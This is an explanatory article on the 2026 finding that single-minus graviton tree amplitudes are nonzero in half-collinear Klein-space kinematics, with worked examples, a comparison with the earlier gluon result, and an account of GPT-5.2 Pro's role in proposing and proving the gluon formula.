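# Nonzero single-minus graviton tree amplitudes and the part GPT-5.2 Pro played in finding them

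## What is a single-minus graviton amplitude?

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a preprint posted on 4 March 2026, shows that a class of amplitudes in quantum gravity, which physicists had usually taken to be zero, is nonzero when the particles' momenta line up in a particular way. This alignment requires either a spacetime with two time directions or momenta that are complex numbers. The preprint is by four physicists, Alfredo Guevara (Institute for Advanced Study), Alexandru Lupsasca (Vanderbilt and OpenAI), David Skinner (Cambridge) and Andrew Strominger (Harvard), together with Kevin Weil, on behalf of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the company's language model GPT-5.2 Pro made the first construction, using as its reference point an earlier paper by the same five people on gluons, the particles that carry the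 strong nuclear force.

### Gravitons, amplitudes and trees

A graviton is the hypothetical particle of gravity. It would be the smallest possible portion of a gravitational wave, as a photon is of a light wave. Nobody has detected one, and there is no complete quantum theory of gravitons that holds at all energies. At low energies, however, physicists can treat general relativity much like any other quantum field theory and calculate what gravitons would do. The graviton has no mass and has spin 2, whereas the gluon and the photon have spin 1.

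Suppose that two gravitons fly in from far away, interact, and four gravitons fly out. For each choice of momenta and spins, the theory gives a complex number called the scattering amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability of the process. Physicists usually calculate the amplitude by drawing Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way the particles can join and split, with lines for particles and vertices where the lines meet. Fixed rules turn each diagram into an algebraic expression, and the amplitude is the sum of these expressions. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles n, yet the sum often simplifies to a very short expression. Much of the work of amplitude researchers is finding such simplifications and explaining them.

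Tree level means keeping only the diagrams without closed loops, which branch the way a tree does. This is the leading approximation to the full answer. It is also the part of the answer that belongs to classical physics, which may seem odd, since Feynman diagrams are a quantum tool. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, works through the connection for a toy field φ that obeys the classical equation

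□φ + (g/2)φ² = 0,

where □ is the operator of the ordinary wave equation and g measures how strongly waves act on one another. Start with two weak waves of momenta k₁ and k₂. Without the φ² term they would pass through each other unchanged. With it, the product of the two waves acts as a source for a third wave of momentum k₁ + k₂, and solving the equation for this third wave gives it a strength proportional to g/(k₁ + k₂)². The same expression comes from a diagram in which two lines meet at a vertex and one line leaves. With more starting waves one puts the new wave back into the φ² term, solves again, and so builds larger trees. No step of the procedure ever closes a loop. The tree amplitude is then the coefficient of the term in which each starting wave occurs exactly once, apart from a standard factor that strips off the last line. Loops come in only when Planck's constant, which sets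 the size of quantum effects, is not negligible.

Einstein's equations work the same way as the toy equation, although the algebra is much harder. *General relativity as a two-dimensional CFT* (2015) therefore describes the tree amplitudes of general relativity as encoding the full non-linearity of Einstein's equations. A nonzero tree amplitude describes how gravitational waves act on one another classically, not a small quantum correction. Some loop diagrams also contribute to classical gravity when heavy bodies are present, as *General Relativity from Scattering Amplitudes* (2018) shows by explicit calculation, but this exception to the division between classical trees and quantum loops doesn't affect the amplitudes discussed here, which contain only gravitons.

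Helicity is a particle's spin along its direction of motion. A graviton's helicity can only be +2 or −2, which correspond to the two circular polarizations of a gravitational wave. Physicists write amplitudes as if every particle were outgoing, so an incoming particle's actual helicity is the opposite of its label. *On-Shell Methods in Perturbative QCD* (2007) also uses this convention. In a single-minus amplitude, exactly one graviton is labeled minus and all the others are labeled plus. In the 2026 preprint, the minus graviton is number n.

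### Spinors and brackets

The formulas for these amplitudes use neither energies nor angles but a pair of more convenient variables. A momentum has four components, the energy E and the three components p_x, p_y and p_z, and one can arrange them in a two-by-two matrix with first row (E + p_z, p_x − ip_y) and second row (p_x + ip_y, E − p_z). The determinant of this matrix is E² − p_x² − p_y² − p_z², which (with the speed of light set to 1) is the squared mass of the particle. For a graviton it is zero. A nonzero two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is always the product of a column and a row, so that

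p = λλ̃.

The two-component objects λ and λ̃ are spinors. They are not unique, since one can double λ and halve λ̃ without changing p. The preprint uses this freedom to make the first component of every λ equal to 1, which gives the frame

λ_i = (1, z_i), λ̃_i = ω_i(1, z̃_i).

Three numbers then describe graviton i. The number ω_i acts as an energy, and z_i and z̃_i together determine its direction of motion.

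For two gravitons i and j there are two natural products of spinors, the angle bracket and the square bracket:

⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j, [ij] = ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j).

Both ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] change sign when i and j trade places. Their product, ⟨ij⟩[ij] = (p_i + p_j)², is the squared total energy of particles i and j as measured by an observer for whom the pair as a whole is at rest.

For example, let graviton 1 have ω = 2, z = 3 and z̃ = 1, and let graviton 2 have ω = 3, z = 1 and z̃ = 5. Then ⟨12⟩ = 3 − 1 = 2 and [12] = 2 × 3 × (1 − 5) = −24, so their product is −48. The determinant of the summed momentum matrices has the same value. The first matrix has rows (2, 2) and (6, 6), and the second has rows (3, 15) and (3, 15). Their sum has rows (5, 17) and (9, 21), so its determinant is 105 − 153 = −48.

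If z₁ changes from 3 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the angle bracket becomes zero, while the square bracket is still −24. The five authors use the term "half-collinear regime" for momenta whose angle brackets all vanish but whose square brackets need not. Their result depends on this special alignment.

### Why calculate with two times?

The example used independent values for z and z̃, which is not allowed in our own spacetime. If E, p_x, p_y and p_z are real, the two off-diagonal entries of the momentum matrix are complex conjugates of each other, so z̃_i must be the complex conjugate of z_i. Then when ⟨ij⟩ is zero, [ij] is zero too, and the two gravitons travel exactly parallel. No real momenta in our spacetime are therefore in the half-collinear regime, where one kind of bracket is zero and the other is not.

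Dropping the factors of i from the matrix frees the two variables from each other. The rows become (E + p_z, p_x − p_y) and (p_x + p_y, E − p_z), whose four entries are independent real numbers. The determinant is now E² + p_y² − p_x² − p_z². Because p_y enters with the same sign as the energy, the y direction has become a second time direction, and spacetime has two time and two space directions instead of one and three. This spacetime, which has (2,2) signature, is called Klein space after the mathematician Felix Klein.

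Theorists work in Klein space because some calculations are easier there, not because they think the world has a second time dimension. They then continue the answer back to ordinary spacetime by treating the momenta as complex variables. Quantum field theorists have long done something similar with Euclidean space, in which all four directions are spatial. *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus* (Atanasov, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods. In Euclidean space, no nonzero real momentum satisfies a particle's mass condition (for a massless particle, four squares would have to add up to zero), so the particles in the calculation are in a sense fictitious. In Klein space, the condition has many real solutions. The symmetry group of Klein space also splits into two parts, one acting on the λ spinors and the other on the λ̃ spinors, and three massless particles can scatter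 without the calculation degenerating.

One drawback of Klein space is that it has no separate past and future in which to place the incoming and outgoing particles. Atanasov and his co-authors found that massless particles arrive from and depart to a single connected region. An amplitude in Klein space therefore describes a set of particles that come in and scatter into nothing. Only continuation back to one time direction can, in principle, recover an ordinary process in which incoming particles precede outgoing ones.

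### Amplitudes that live on special momenta

The remaining idea is the delta function. A rectangle of width 0.1 and height 10 over the point x = 0 has area 1, and so does one of width 0.01 and height 100. The delta function δ(x) is the limit as the rectangle gets narrower and taller while its area stays 1. It is zero for every x other than 0, yet the area under it is 1. No ordinary function has this property, so mathematicians class it as a distribution, an object that yields a number only when it is multiplied by a smooth function and integrated. Integrating δ(x − a) against a smooth function gives the function's value at a, so δ(x − 2) integrated against x² + 1 gives 5. The standard physical example is the density of a point charge, which is zero everywhere except at the charge, even though the total charge is nonzero.

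Every scattering amplitude contains delta functions, since momentum conservation forbids all processes in which the momenta do not balance. With all particles counted as outgoing, the four components of momentum must each add up to zero, and each condition contributes one delta function. Physicists usually leave these four unwritten and treat what remains as an ordinary function of the momenta. For single-minus amplitudes in Klein space this habit fails. Apart from constant factors, the amplitude in the frame above has the form

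M × δ(z₁ − z_n) δ(z₂ − z_n) ⋯ δ(z_{n−1} − z_n) × δ(Σω_i) δ(Σω_i z̃_i).

The first group of delta functions makes all the z's equal, so every angle bracket vanishes. The last two delta functions impose what remains of momentum conservation when the z's are equal. The factor M is the stripped amplitude, which depends only on the square brackets. Most of the work in the preprint goes into finding M.

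The amplitude for n gravitons has n − 1 delta functions in the first group and two in the second, so it imposes n + 1 conditions on the momenta. Momentum conservation alone imposes four. The two counts match for three gravitons, but for four or more the amplitude imposes extra conditions, so it is zero for almost all momenta that conserve energy and momentum. A physicist who evaluates it at a typical point will correctly find zero and have no reason to suspect that it is nonzero elsewhere. Finding the nonzero part requires integrating over a range of momenta that includes the half-collinear ones, as one would for wave packets, whose momenta always have some spread.

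Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, argue that tree amplitudes in Klein space generally have two parts and that both belong in the amplitude. One is a rational function of the brackets, which holds at generic momenta and which everybody writes down. The other is distributional, and people usually omit it. Amplitudes with two minus labels have both parts, but in the single-minus case the rational part is identically zero, so only the distributional part remains. The paper is mostly about gluons and their supersymmetric relatives, but the point concerns tree amplitudes in general, and the paper also extends the construction to a supersymmetric theory of gravity.

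### The helicity ladder

Physicists sort amplitudes by the number of minus labels. The table lists the first three cases for gravitons at tree level. Its last column compares the true total helicity before and after scattering when two gravitons come in and four go out, with the minus labels on incoming particles.

| Minus labels | Name | Tree amplitude at generic momenta | Total helicity, before → after |
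|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all-plus | zero, as there are no diagrams | −4 → +8 |
| 1 | single-minus | zero, as the diagrams cancel | 0 → +8 |
| 2 | MHV | nonzero | +4 → +8 |

MHV stands for "maximally helicity violating", because the jump from +4 to +8 was the largest for which the tree amplitude did not vanish. If single-minus amplitudes are nonzero anywhere, the name is strictly inaccurate.

Miller explains by counting why all-plus tree amplitudes are zero. With a suitable choice of variables, every vertex of the theory has at least one minus leg, and every internal line joins a minus leg to a plus leg. A tree with V vertices has V − 1 internal lines, which use up V − 1 minus legs, so at least one minus leg must be external. An all-plus tree diagram therefore cannot exist, whatever the momenta. This argument does not rule out single-minus trees. For a tree to have exactly one external minus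 leg, every vertex must have exactly one minus leg, and the only such vertex joins two plus legs and one minus leg. It is also the only vertex of self-dual gravity, a simplified theory whose classical solutions contain only waves of positive helicity. One can draw any number of single-minus trees with this vertex. At generic momenta they cancel, which is a weaker reason for the amplitude to be zero than the absence of any diagrams.

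Physicists routinely assumed that all-plus and single-minus tree amplitudes vanish. *n-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (2015) starts from this assumption and goes on to the one-loop amplitudes, which are not zero. Nonzero single-minus amplitudes were therefore already known as a quantum effect, and the 2026 result was new because it concerned the classical level. Miller's chart of amplitudes, from August 2026, still lists the single-minus tree amplitudes as zero, but a footnote acknowledges the recent finding that they are distributional and not identically zero.

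The chart also has an older qualification, "except 3-pt", because the single-minus tree amplitude for three particles was already known to be nonzero at special momenta. We can see this by adding a third graviton to gravitons 1 and 2 from earlier, keeping z = 1 for all three. The third has ω = −5 and z̃ = 3.4, where the negative ω marks it as incoming. Momentum balances, since 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 and 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 − 5 × 3.4 = 0. All angle brackets are zero, and the square brackets [12], [23] and [31] all equal −24. The stripped amplitude for three gravitons is the absolute value of [12], here 24. With real momenta in our own spacetime, the amplitude vanishes, because conservation requires (p₁ + p₂)² = p₃² = 0, so ⟨12⟩[12] = 0 and both brackets vanish together.

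The three-particle amplitude has proved useful even though it doesn't describe a process that could take place. *On-Shell Methods in Perturbative QCD* notes that Goroff and Sagnotti used complex momenta for three gravitons when they calculated the two-loop divergence of Einstein gravity, one of the classic results on why gravity is hard to quantize. Brandhuber and colleagues add that three-particle amplitudes are the starting point for a recursion that theorists now use to build tree amplitudes for more particles, including those for real momenta.

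The 2026 preprint extends the exception from three gravitons to any number. Its five authors derive a recursion relation for the amplitudes and solve it as a sum over trees. They reduce this sum to a product of n − 2 simple factors for certain decays of one graviton into n − 1 others. Under some assumptions about how smoothly the amplitude depends on the momenta, they also show that an infinite-dimensional symmetry generates the n-graviton amplitude for these decays step by step from the three-graviton amplitude.

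## Why were these amplitudes expected to vanish, and where does the argument fail?

Physicists had two main arguments that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish. One relies on counting the momenta in the numerators of the Feynman diagrams, and the other on multiplying a finite quantity by zero. Both are correct for typical momenta, but they involve dividing by angle brackets, so they fail in the half-collinear regime, where those brackets are zero.

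### Counting momenta

A particle with spin has a polarization as well as a momentum, which specifies the direction in which its wave oscillates. For a gluon the polarization is a vector ε. For a graviton it is a product of two such vectors, so n gravitons bring 2n polarization vectors into the calculation. Like the momentum of a massless particle, each vector is a two-by-two matrix made of a column times a row. For a plus graviton j and the minus graviton n, the matrices are

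ε_j⁺ = √2 r λ̃_j / ⟨rj⟩, ε_n⁻ = √2 λ_n s / [sn].

Here r and s are reference spinors, which one can choose freely as long as the denominators are not zero. Witten explains in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* that the choice does not affect the amplitude, because a different reference spinor only adds a multiple of the particle's momentum to its polarization vector, which is a gauge transformation.

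The dot product of two vectors in this form is proportional to the angle bracket of their columns times the square bracket of their rows. If all the plus gravitons share the same r, the dot product of any two plus vectors is zero because ⟨rr⟩ = 0. The dot product of the minus vector with a plus vector is proportional to ⟨nr⟩, so choosing r = λ_n makes it zero too. All 2n vectors are then orthogonal to one another.

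An amplitude is a number, so in each of its terms every polarization vector must form a dot product with another vector. The polarization vectors are mutually orthogonal, so in a nonzero term each must pair with a momentum. Momenta appear in the numerators only through the vertices. In general relativity each vertex contributes two, because every interaction term contains two derivatives. A tree with n external lines has at most n − 2 vertices, so there are at most 2(n − 2) momenta for 2n polarization vectors. With four gravitons, for example, there are eight polarization vectors and at most four momenta. Some polarization vectors in each term must therefore pair with each other, so every term is zero.

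For gluons both counts are halved, to n vectors and at most n − 2 momenta. *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* (1993) cites this case as an example of the power of spinor methods, since a single choice of reference momenta makes infinitely many Feynman diagrams vanish. The same review explains that the argument works only at tree level, because a one-loop diagram with n external lines can have n vertices, enough for every polarization vector to pair with a momentum. The one-loop amplitudes are nonzero. The argument also does not eliminate MHV amplitudes, because r would have to be proportional to the λ spinors of both minus particles at once.

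*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) locates the gap in the choice r = λ_n. With this choice, the denominator of each plus vector is ⟨nj⟩, so the vector is infinite when ⟨nj⟩ = 0. In the frame used earlier, let r be (1, ρ). The plus vectors are finite only if ρ differs from every z_j, and they are orthogonal to the minus vector only if ρ = z_n. If some z_j equals z_n, no value of ρ meets both conditions. One can still calculate with a different r, but then the vectors are not all orthogonal, and the counting no longer shows that the amplitude vanishes.

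This gap leaves open whether the amplitude is nonzero. The proof fails when even one ⟨nj⟩ is zero, but Guevara and colleagues state in their gluon paper that one can show by induction that the amplitude is zero unless all the angle brackets vanish.

### Multiplying by zero

The other argument gives more detail about what happens inside the gap. It starts from an off-shell current, the sum of all tree diagrams in which n − 1 plus-helicity gravitons merge into one line. "Off-shell" means that this line's momentum p_n need not satisfy p_n² = 0, as a real graviton's must. The current includes a factor of 1/p_n² for this line. To get the amplitude, one multiplies the current by p_n² to remove this factor and then lets p_n² go to zero.

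Miller gives the proof for gravity. In each Feynman diagram, every internal line contributes a factor 1/P², where P is the momentum on the line. In the sum of the diagrams, these factors combine so that the only denominators left are angle brackets of pairs of gravitons. The sum therefore has no factor 1/p_n², so the current stays finite as p_n² goes to zero, and p_n² times the current also goes to zero.

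A case with four gravitons shows the cancellation. Let gravitons 1, 2 and 3 each have ω = 1, with z = 4, 3 and 0 and z̃ = 7, 0 and 5. Momentum conservation then gives graviton 4, the minus one, ω = −3, z = 7/3 and z̃ = 4. The brackets are ⟨12⟩ = 1, ⟨23⟩ = 3, ⟨13⟩ = 4, [12] = 7, [23] = −5 and [13] = 2. There are three diagrams, which differ in which pair of gravitons merges first. If 1 and 2 merge first, the diagram, without its last line and apart from constants that all three share, is

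[12]² ([13] + [23])² / (⟨12⟩[12]) = 49 × 9 / 7 = 63.

The diagram in which 1 and 3 merge first gives 72, and the one in which 2 and 3 merge first gives −135. The three diagrams sum to zero.

The current is the limit of this sum divided by p₄², as both go to zero. Miller's formula gives it directly as a sum over ways of linking the gravitons, with a factor [ij]/⟨ij⟩ for each link (in a frame where the reference spinor drops out). Three gravitons can form three chains, with graviton 1, 2 or 3 in the middle. The chain with 2 in the middle gives 7 × (−5/3) = −35/3, and the other two give 7/2 and −5/6. The current is therefore −9, which is finite, so multiplying it by p₄² = 0 gives zero.

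This argument fails when an angle bracket vanishes and the square bracket does not. The link [ij]/⟨ij⟩ is then infinite, and its product with zero is indeterminate. For three gravitons, the current of gravitons 1 and 2 is [12]/⟨12⟩ and p₃² = ⟨12⟩[12], so their product is [12]², which has no factor that vanishes with ⟨12⟩. Momentum conservation supplies the delta functions. Two of its four conditions are (z₁ − z₃)λ̃₁ + (z₂ − z₃)λ̃₂ = 0, and the corresponding delta function equals δ(z₁ − z₃)δ(z₂ − z₃)/|[12]|. Dividing [12]² by |[12]| leaves |[12]|, the stripped three-graviton amplitude.

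### A delta function from p² times the current

With four or more gravitons, momentum conservation alone does not force the gravitons into the half-collinear regime, and the extra delta functions have to come from the current. They come from a detail that one can usually ignore. Quantum field theorists write the factor for an internal line as 1/(p² + iε), where ε is a small positive number that they send to zero at the end. This is the Feynman prescription, and it matters only near p² = 0. To see its effect, subtract two fractions:

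1/(x + iε) − 1/(x − iε) = −2iε/(x² + ε²).

At x = 1 the right-hand side is about −0.2i for ε = 0.1 and about −0.02i for ε = 0.01, so it shrinks to zero. At x = 0 it grows from −20i to −200i. The area under the curve 2ε/(x² + ε²) is 2π for every ε, so the limit is a delta function. Guevara and colleagues normalize δ(x) to have area 2π instead of 1, which gives

1/(x + iε) − 1/(x − iε) = −iδ(x).

Now return to the four gravitons. Keep their ω's and z̃'s, but let the z's vary, and write x for ⟨12⟩ and y for ⟨23⟩. In these variables p₄² = 9x − 3y. Graviton 4 is massless when y = 3x, as it was in the example, where x was 1 and y was 3. The chain with graviton 2 in the middle is [12][23]/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩) = −35/(xy), and multiplying it by p₄² gives

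−35 (9x − 3y)/(xy) = −35 (9/y − 3/x).

If y = 3x, the two fractions cancel for every x except 0. At x = 0 both are infinite, and the iε decides what is left. Since the prescription adds iε to p² = ⟨ij⟩[ij] and not to the angle bracket itself, the sign depends on the square bracket. Because [12] is positive, x becomes x + iε, and because [23] is negative, y becomes y − iε. Setting y = 3x then gives

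9/(3x − iε) − 3/(x + iε) = 3 [1/(x − iε) − 1/(x + iε)] = 3iδ(x),

where ε/3 counts as just another small positive number. The chain therefore leaves −105iδ(x) instead of zero.

Momentum conservation contributes the factor δ(9x − 3y), which equals δ(y)/3 at x = 0. The result is −35iδ(x)δ(y), which is zero unless ⟨12⟩ and ⟨23⟩ both vanish. The factor δ(x) is the fifth condition on the momenta, in addition to the four from momentum conservation. The stripped amplitude is defined without the delta functions and the powers of i, so this chain contributes 35.

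The same steps give 10 for the chain with graviton 3 in the middle. In the chain with graviton 1 in the middle, both square brackets are positive and both denominators have +iε, so the two fractions cancel even at x = 0 and the chain contributes nothing. The stripped amplitude is therefore 35 + 10 = 45, whereas the diagrams for these same four gravitons added up to zero when their z's were different. The value 45 agrees with Guevara and colleagues' general formula for four gravitons.

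### The supersymmetry argument

Another argument, given by Bern, Dixon and colleagues in *One-Loop n-Point Helicity Amplitudes in (Self-Dual) Gravity*, uses supersymmetry, a symmetry that pairs each boson with a fermion, rather than diagrams. They note that the all-plus and single-minus amplitudes vanish in a supersymmetric theory of gravity. Ordinary gravity is not supersymmetric, but its graviton tree amplitudes are the same, because the gravitons' fermionic partners never appear in a tree diagram whose external particles are all bosons. In *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, Dixon (1996) likewise attributes the vanishing of the gluon amplitudes to an "effective" supersymmetry at tree level.

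The delta functions pass through this argument too. Supersymmetry relates the single-minus amplitude 𝓜 to an amplitude 𝓜′ in which fermions replace the minus graviton n and one plus graviton j. Up to a sign, the relation is λ_j𝓜 + λ_n𝓜′ = 0. Taking the angle bracket with λ_n removes the second term and leaves

⟨nj⟩ 𝓜 = 0.

If ⟨nj⟩ is not zero, dividing by it gives 𝓜 = 0. But the equation x f(x) = 0 also has the solution f(x) = δ(x), since δ(x) is zero wherever x is nonzero. The relation holds for every plus graviton j, so supersymmetry allows an amplitude proportional to δ(z₁ − z_n)⋯δ(z_{n−1} − z_n), and the single-minus amplitude has this form.

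### Why ordinary spacetime is different

For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] cannot vanish separately. According to Bern and colleagues, both brackets have absolute value √s_ij, where s_ij = (p_i + p_j)², and differ only by a phase.

This completes the second argument. Each link in the current is a ratio [ij]/⟨ij⟩ of absolute value 1, so it stays finite however close to collinear two gravitons are, and no infinity compensates for p_n² = 0.

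In Klein space the two brackets are independent, so the link [ij]/⟨ij⟩ can grow without limit as ⟨ij⟩ goes to zero. The calculation with x and y also relied on this independence, because it varied the z's while holding the z̃'s fixed. It also required x to be real, since the delta function was defined on a real line.

Complex momenta also allow ⟨ij⟩ = 0 with [ij] ≠ 0, but they need more care because a delta function of a complex variable is not the same as one of a real variable. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues derive their results in Klein space and say only that they believe the amplitudes also exist for complex momenta. They leave the continuation between the two as an interesting question.

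### How physicists had worded the claim

Many papers stated the result without conditions on the momenta. In 1998 Bern and colleagues wrote that the tree amplitudes of self-dual gravity "all vanish on-shell", with no exception for three gravitons. *Tree Amplitudes in Gauge Theory as Scalar MHV Diagrams* (2004) makes the same claim for gauge theory: a tree amplitude with n or n − 1 positive helicities "vanishes identically". *A Tale of Two Loops* (2017) says that one-minus gluon amplitudes are zero at tree level, and supports this with a version of the counting argument that compares mass dimensions instead of numbers of momenta.

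Taken literally, these statements are wrong in Klein space, where wave packets that include half-collinear momenta can give a nonzero result. The amplitude still vanishes whenever the angle brackets are not all zero, and most uses of the claim need only this weaker form. For instance, Bern and colleagues used the claim to show that the one-loop all-plus amplitudes have no branch cuts in four dimensions. Each cut splits the loop into two tree amplitudes, at least one of which vanishes. When the external gravitons have typical momenta, neither tree is half-collinear, so the reasoning still holds.

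The condition sometimes appeared in the older work. *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* specifies for the all-plus case that the reference momentum must differ from every particle's momentum. For the single-minus case, it uses the minus particle's momentum as the reference for all the others, which works only if none of their momenta is aligned with it. The review does not cover the case where one is.

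Witten came closest to the later result in 2003, in a study of gluon amplitudes that also used a spacetime with two time directions. He described each gluon by a point in twistor space, a space introduced by Roger Penrose. The coordinates of the point are λ and a second spinor μ, which one obtains from λ̃ by a Fourier transform, much as one obtains position from momentum in quantum mechanics. Witten conjectured that an amplitude with q minus gluons and l loops is nonzero only if all the points lie on an algebraic curve of degree

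d = q − 1 + l.

For tree-level MHV amplitudes, q = 2 and l = 0, so d = 1 and the points lie on a straight line. For all-plus trees, d = −1, and no curve has a negative degree. For single-minus trees, d = 0, and a connected curve of degree zero is a single point. Gluons at one point of twistor space have proportional λ spinors, so every angle bracket is zero, which is the half-collinear regime.

Witten nevertheless presented the degrees −1 and 0 as a new way to see why these amplitudes vanish. Earlier in the same paper, he had stated that the single-minus amplitude is zero for more than three gluons, but not for three. In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues credit him with observing that single-minus tree amplitudes are supported at a point in twistor space, and they also cite a 2004 paper by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. The degree formula thus gave the right momenta 22 years before anyone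 published the amplitudes for an arbitrary number of gluons.

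## What had the gluon paper shown, and what changes for gravity?

Guevara and colleagues posted their gluon paper in February 2026, about three weeks before the graviton paper. They showed that single-minus gluon amplitudes are nonzero in the half-collinear regime, and they gave a one-line formula for the decay of one gluon into any number of others. Most of the graviton calculation follows the same route, but gravitons have no color, and each vertex contributes the square of a bracket instead of the bracket itself.

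### Amplitudes made of signs

Gluons carry color, the strong force's version of electric charge. Physicists write a gluon amplitude as a sum over the orders in which the particles can be arranged around a circle. Each order contributes a factor that depends only on the colors, multiplied by a color-ordered amplitude that depends only on momenta and helicities. Within a given order, only neighboring particles or groups of neighbors can merge. Four gluons have six orders and therefore six color-ordered amplitudes.

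Let A be the stripped amplitude for gluons, and let sg[12] stand for the sign of [12], which is +1 or −1. For three and four gluons,

A(123) = sg[12],

A(1234) = ½ (sg[23] sg[41] + sg[12] sg[34]).

We can evaluate this for the four particles of the previous section, taken as gluons. Their z̃'s are 7, 0, 5 and 4, with ω = 1 for the first three and −3 for the minus particle. Besides [12] = 7, [23] = −5 and [13] = 2, we need [41] = 9, [24] = 12 and [34] = −3. Both terms in A(1234) are −1, so A(1234) = −1. With the same momenta, the order 1324 gives +1 and the order 2134 gives 0.

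Changing the size of a bracket, say [12] from 7 to 700, doesn't change A as long as no sign changes. The stripped amplitude is therefore an integer that stays constant throughout a region of momenta, which Guevara and colleagues call a chamber, and can jump only at a wall, where some bracket changes sign. From five gluons on, there are also walls where a sum such as [12] + [13] changes sign. The expressions grow quickly, from eight terms for five gluons to 32 for six, and the authors write that "a more concise formula is needed".

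### The formula for decays

They found one for decay kinematics, in which the minus gluon is incoming and all the others are outgoing. In Klein space, whether a particle is incoming depends on the frame, so the condition only requires a frame in which ω is negative for the minus gluon and positive for the rest. Momentum conservation then implies that the minus gluon's z̃ is the average of the outgoing gluons' z̃'s, weighted by their ω's. In the example, 4 is the average of 7, 0 and 5.

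The gluon paper gives the minus gluon the number 1. A color-ordered amplitude does not change when all the particles move one place around the circle, so we can call it n, as in the graviton paper. The formula is then

A(12…n) = the product, for m from 1 to n − 2, of ½ (sg[m, m+1] + sg[n, 1…m]),

where [n, 1…m] is the sum [n1] + [n2] + … + [nm]. Each factor is half the sum of two signs, so it is +1, −1 or 0, and so is the whole product.

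For the four gluons there are two factors. The first is ½ (sg[12] + sg[41]) = ½ (1 + 1) = 1. The second depends on [41] + [42] = 9 − 12 = −3, so it is ½ (sg[23] − 1) = ½ (−1 − 1) = −1. The product is −1, as before.

The formula can also be read as a rule about the running average of z̃, taken over the outgoing gluons in order. Whenever the running average is above the overall average, the next gluon must have a lower z̃ than the current one, and whenever it is below, the next must have a higher z̃. If any step breaks the rule, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise each step down contributes +1 and each step up −1. In the order 2134, the z̃'s are 0, 7 and 5, with an overall average of 4. The step from 0 to 7 is allowed, but the running average is then 3.5, so the next z̃ must be higher than 7. It is 5, so A(2134) = 0.

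### Why the formula holds

The recursion for general half-collinear momenta divides the ordered list of gluons into consecutive blocks. It uses two products, V and V̄, each with one factor for every way to cut the list in two. Each cut gives two comparisons, one between the weighted averages of z̃ on its left and right, and one between the two gluons on either side of it. For outgoing gluons, V̄ is nonzero only if the two comparisons agree at every cut, and V only if they disagree at every cut.

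The comparisons cannot disagree at every cut. Each cut contributes the difference between the two neighboring z̃'s times the bracket [L, R] of everything on the left with everything on the right. These contributions add up to the sum of ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)² over all pairs, which is positive because all the ω's are. In the example, the cuts give 63 + 15 = 78 and the pairs give 49 + 4 + 25 = 78. At least one cut must therefore contribute a positive amount. The comparisons agree at that cut, so V = 0.

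Every block of two or more gluons then contributes zero, so only the division into single gluons remains. The amplitude therefore equals V̄, a product with one factor per cut. Rewriting each factor in terms of signs gives the formula.

Guevara and colleagues also tested their formula against properties that any color-ordered amplitude must have, none of which is obvious from the formula itself. One of these follows from replacing a gluon with a photon. Photons do not interact with gluons, so the color-ordered amplitudes for all possible positions of that particle must add up to zero. Moving particle 1 through the other three gives A(1234) = −1, A(2134) = 0 and A(2314) = +1, which add up to zero. They also checked the more general Kleiss–Kuijf relations and Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes how an amplitude changes when one adds a particle of very low energy.

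### Who did what

The physicists had been stuck on the problem before they used GPT-5.2. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for the amplitudes, and the group gave it to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, but "it just fumbled," Strominger said. In January 2026 Strominger took the problem to OpenAI, where his former student Lupsasca worked.

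In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), Lupsasca describes how the formula was found and proved. The human authors had calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these results to short products, identified a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2, run with additional software, then derived the same formula and produced a proof in roughly 12 hours. The physicists spent another week reviewing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

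The paper credits the proof to a second model, "a new internal OpenAI model", which Lupsasca describes slightly differently, as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2. It is unclear who thought of restricting the problem to decay kinematics. This would be useful to know because the short products that GPT-5.2 Pro found hold only there, and choosing the right special case is often a large part of such work. Neither point affects whether the formula is correct, since a physicist can follow the proof without relying on either model.

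### From gluons to gravitons

Both calculations build the off-shell current by joining smaller currents. When a group A of gluons merges with a group B, the vertex contributes [A, B], the bracket of their summed λ̃ spinors. For gravitons it contributes [A, B]².

Gravitons carry no color, so their amplitudes also have no fixed particle order. An ordered list of four gluons can be split into a left and a right part in three ways, while an unordered set of four gravitons can be split into two groups in seven ways. For ten particles, the numbers are 9 and 511.

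The same freedom changes the current at generic momenta. For gluons in a fixed order, the current is a single chain of factors, 1/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩…). Parke and Taylor's 1986 formula for MHV gluon amplitudes contains the same kind of chain, but closed into a circle. For gravitons, the current is the sum over linking patterns from the previous section. Each pattern is a spanning tree, which connects all the particles without a loop. Three gravitons have 3 spanning trees, four have 16 and five have 125.

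| | Gluons | Gravitons |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | ordered around a circle | unordered set |
| Vertex joining groups A and B | [A, B] | [A, B]² |
| Current at generic momenta | one Parke–Taylor chain | sum over spanning trees |
| Stripped amplitude for three | sign of [12] | absolute value of [12] |
| Stripped amplitude within a chamber | constant integer | polynomial in the brackets |
| Factor for adding a low-energy particle s | half the sum of two signs, one for each neighbor of s | half the sum of the absolute values of [sj] over all other particles j |
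| Relations between orderings | cyclic symmetry, photon and Kleiss–Kuijf relations | the amplitude is the same for every ordering |

### How a sign becomes a magnitude

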